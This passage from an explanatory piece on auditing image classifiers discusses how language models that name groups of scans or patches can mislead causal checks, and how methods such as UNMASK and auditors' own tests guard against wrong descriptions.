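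A wrong name can also make the causal check misleading. If the naming model describes a group of scans as "dense bone" when they really share a scanner, an auditor might edit the bone, see no effect and dismiss the group. *UNMASK* avoids part of this problem by using code to confirm that a cue is present or gone, and by using a different company's model to check the edits. But GPT-4o alone proposes the cues, and each one has to fit in a line of code, which rules out most cues of topic or style.

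Some steps don't depend on the naming model. Kuhn and colleagues choose which patches to delete by their similarity inside the classifier, so the deletion would work even if LLaVA had described them wrongly. An auditor can measure the effect of deleting a group before reading its description, and look at the pictures whenever the effect is large and the description sounds harmless. The auditor can also test the naming model by adding a known artefact, such as a faint colour shift, to half of a set of images and checking whether it describes the two halves differently.
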